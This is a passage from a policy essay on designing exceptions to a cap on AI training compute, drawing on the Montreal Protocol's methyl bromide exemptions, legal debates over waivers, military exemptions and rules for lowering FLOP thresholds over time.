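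Money may also fail to make up for the harm. If a training run could kill a large part of humanity, a fee would let a company buy the right to risk other people's lives without their consent. A government that sets a pollution fee too low can raise it the next year, but raising the fee for training runs does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

A fee is also risky if harm rises steeply with the number of runs, as Martin Weitzman (1974) showed in *Prices vs. Quantities*. Suppose two runs do harm of 8 each, but a third would start a race that does harm of 100. If the regulator has estimated the developers' gains correctly, a fee of 8 leads to two runs. But if a third developer, whose gain the regulator estimated at 7, would actually gain 9, that developer also pays the fee and the race begins. The regulator could prevent this by auctioning only two permits. If even the first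 run might be catastrophic, the regulator should sell no permits.

### The methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, mills and warehouses. Because it damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. Governments could apply to exempt "critical" uses that had no feasible alternative. They had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market, that existing stocks were not enough and that someone was working on alternatives. A committee of technical experts reviewed the applications every year, and the member countries then decided how much to allow.

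The amounts below are in tonnes. The 2025 amounts come from *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, and the rest come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's technology panel, TEAP.

| Year | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | – |
| 2007 | 9,161 | – |
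| 2009 | 5,255 | – |
| 2011 | 2,343 | – |
| 2013 | 611 | – |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 |

The early exemptions were large. The United States received 9,553 tonnes for 2005, about 37% of its 1991 consumption, although the treaty had required rich countries to cut their consumption to 30% of the 1991 level by 2003. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records a 2004 compromise that capped new production separately from use, so that growers would draw on stocks for the difference. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the country's exemption for 2005.

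Several things then reduced the exempted amounts. Each exemption expired, so governments had to justify it again, and the experts could recommend less than governments requested. The experts started from the last approved amount, and member countries had agreed to avoid increases. Growers also had more alternatives, including other fumigants, steam and growing plants without soil. International funding helped developing countries replace over 90% of their controlled uses by 2015.

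The review did not force a reduction every year. Canada received the same 5.261 tonnes each year from 2015 to 2020 for strawberry nurseries on Prince Edward Island, where the province feared other fumigants would contaminate groundwater. Canada later promised not to apply for 2026. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that no government applied in 2026 and that the phase-out of these uses is complete.

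A separate exemption, known as quarantine and pre-shipment use, covers treating traded goods for pests. It has no ceiling and requires no yearly application. Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes under it in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the amount allowed under the critical-use exemption that year. TEAP considers several alternatives at least as effective for pre-shipment treatment. Some quarantine uses are hard to replace, so the lack of review explains only part of the difference.

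Applicants for critical uses paid no fee, but they had to justify the exemption each year, with a good chance of getting less than before. Yearly renewal might work less well for AI. Many growers could switch once they had a good substitute, while frontier developers will keep wanting more compute. A developer also keeps its model after a one-year exemption ends, whereas a grower needs more gas for the next crop.

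### The dispute over waiver powers

The methyl bromide committee worked from published criteria, but many laws give officials much more freedom to grant waivers. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, defends such powers. It argues that Congress is often too divided to update its laws. If Congress writes a detailed rule and lets an agency waive it, Congress still sets the starting point, and the agency has to justify departing from the rule.

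One example is the No Child Left Behind Act, which required schools to bring every pupil up to standard in reading and mathematics by 2014. Schools were clearly going to miss the target, and Congress had not revised it. From 2011 the Obama administration offered to release states from the deadline if they adopted certain reforms.

In *Government by Waiver*, Epstein (2011) worries that an official who can excuse a company from the law can ask for something in return, and that the company may be afraid to sue because it will need the same official's approval again. Waivers also favour those with good lawyers and political connections. By early March 2011, the health department had granted 1,040 one-year waivers from the new health-insurance law to employers, unions and others with very limited plans. Epstein asks what happened to employers who could not manage the application process.

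Later that year, Congress's audit office found that the department had approved about 95% of applications. This makes favouritism among applicants less likely, but the question about those who never applied remains open.

Barron and Rakoff's argument is strongest on a compute cap's threshold, which will become outdated faster than Congress can act. Officials would know every frontier developer by name, so Epstein's argument is strongest on waivers for single companies. A law could therefore give an agency broad power to change the threshold for everyone but little power to exempt one company.

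Equal treatment would also make the cap more believable. In the five-developer example, enforcing the cap against one company causes a loss of 4. If excusing that company meant excusing the others too, the regulator would refuse, because it would be giving up a cap worth 10 to avoid a loss of 4. Epstein would also forbid officials from attaching conditions unrelated to the application. They could ask a developer for more safety testing, but not for a data centre in a favoured state.

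### Safety research and emergencies

An exception is harder to abuse if someone other than the applicant decides whether it applies, it depends on a fact others can check, it expires, and using it requires the applicant to give something up. The table shows how four exceptions to a compute cap might meet these conditions.

| Exception | Who decides | On what fact | For how long | At what price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
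| Safety research | A technical body | The run adds to an existing model and fits within a national allowance | One project | Publishing the methods and results |
| Emergency | A health or disaster authority, then the technical body | A declared emergency that developers cannot cause | 30 days, renewable | A fee, and handing over the model afterwards |
| National security | The other treaty parties | Computing power measured at a declared site | One year | Inspections |
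| Revised threshold | An expert panel, using a formula | The compute needed to pass a fixed set of tests | Until the next yearly revision | None, since it applies to everyone |

Much safety research needs no exception from a training cap, because testing a model mostly means running it. The difficult case is a researcher who wants to train a model above the cap to study its dangers, since this would create the kind of model the cap is meant to prevent. Developers could also pass off other work as safety research, but a limit on total exempt compute would contain the damage. If all exempt safety research in a country could use no more than 10²⁴ FLOP a year, then even if developers misused all of it, they would add only as much training each year as one run at the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

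The Montreal Protocol treats emergencies similarly. According to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*, a country may use up to 20 tonnes of the gas in an emergency, roughly 0.1% of the critical-use exemptions for 2005. The country notifies the treaty's secretariat, and experts assess the case afterwards.

Frontier training takes months, so in most emergencies relief from a deployment limit would be more useful than relief from a compute cap. A smaller, specialised model might be an exception. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just over the ceiling in the draft treaty. During a pandemic, a country might reasonably want to train something similar. A rival's progress in AI should not count as an emergency, because someone could claim it at any time.

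### Could a military exemption swallow the cap?

Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exemption from a compute cap could make the cap largely ineffective. A military cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed for six months could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 800 times the ceiling in the draft treaty.

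If the main danger is that people lose control of a very capable model, it makes little difference whether a company or an army trains it. Secrecy would make mistakes harder for outsiders to notice. Armed forces also buy much of their technology from private companies, so a developer could train a model under a defence contract and later sell a version to the public. Other countries would see a large secret project, assume the worst and start their own.

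GATT shows how far a country can stretch such an exception if it judges its own case. The agreement lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as war. In 2018 the United States cited national security when it imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, including metal from allies such as Canada. World Trade Organization panels ruled in 2022 that the security exception did not justify the tariffs, but the United States rejected the rulings.

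The main argument for a military exemption is that great powers might reject a cap without one, and a cap with an exemption could be better than one they don't sign. But states have accepted strict limits on their armed forces before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country have at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Countries must declare the sites that make these chemicals and open the sites to inspection.

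A compute treaty could likewise let each state use a small amount of computing power to train military models at a declared site. Inspectors could measure the computing power without seeing the data or the finished model, although states would still worry about spying. Armed forces could also use any model trained below the ceiling, and such models would handle many tasks in logistics, translation and image recognition.

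Whether to allow larger exceptions depends on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to slow AI down so that society can adapt, a fixed military quota above the ceiling might be acceptable for the sake of agreement. If it is meant to stop anyone from building models that nobody knows how to control, a military exemption defeats that purpose, however good the inspections are. An open-ended exemption that each state interprets for itself would defeat either purpose.

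### Lowering the threshold as training improves

Revising the FLOP threshold is the one change in the table that would usually make the cap stricter. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a threshold meant to hold capability steady after t years is

10²⁴ × (1/3)ᵗ FLOP

The last column below shows how soon 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty allows without monitoring, could reach the threshold at half speed.

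| Years from the start | Threshold (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |

After three years, the European Commission's small example model, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, would be over the limit. Governments would also have to monitor smaller clusters, which would affect many more universities and small companies. At some point, the cost of enforcing the cap against all of them may exceed the cap's benefits.

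An expert panel could measure progress by finding the smallest training run that passes a fixed set of tests. But developers would have a reason to hide their most efficient methods, since revealing them would lower the threshold. The law could counter this by cutting the threshold by two-thirds every year unless developers produced evidence that progress had been slower. Developers would then benefit from showing the panel their methods, as the waste industry benefited from helping the EPA.

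An automatic cut can also be too large. If the compute needed fell by only half each year, the threshold after three years would be more than three times stricter than intended. The panel should be able to correct the rate, using published measurements and applying the new threshold to everyone. A developer that had built too much would see such a correction as much like a waiver, so the panel should announce the date of each revision years ahead and refuse requests for revisions between those dates.
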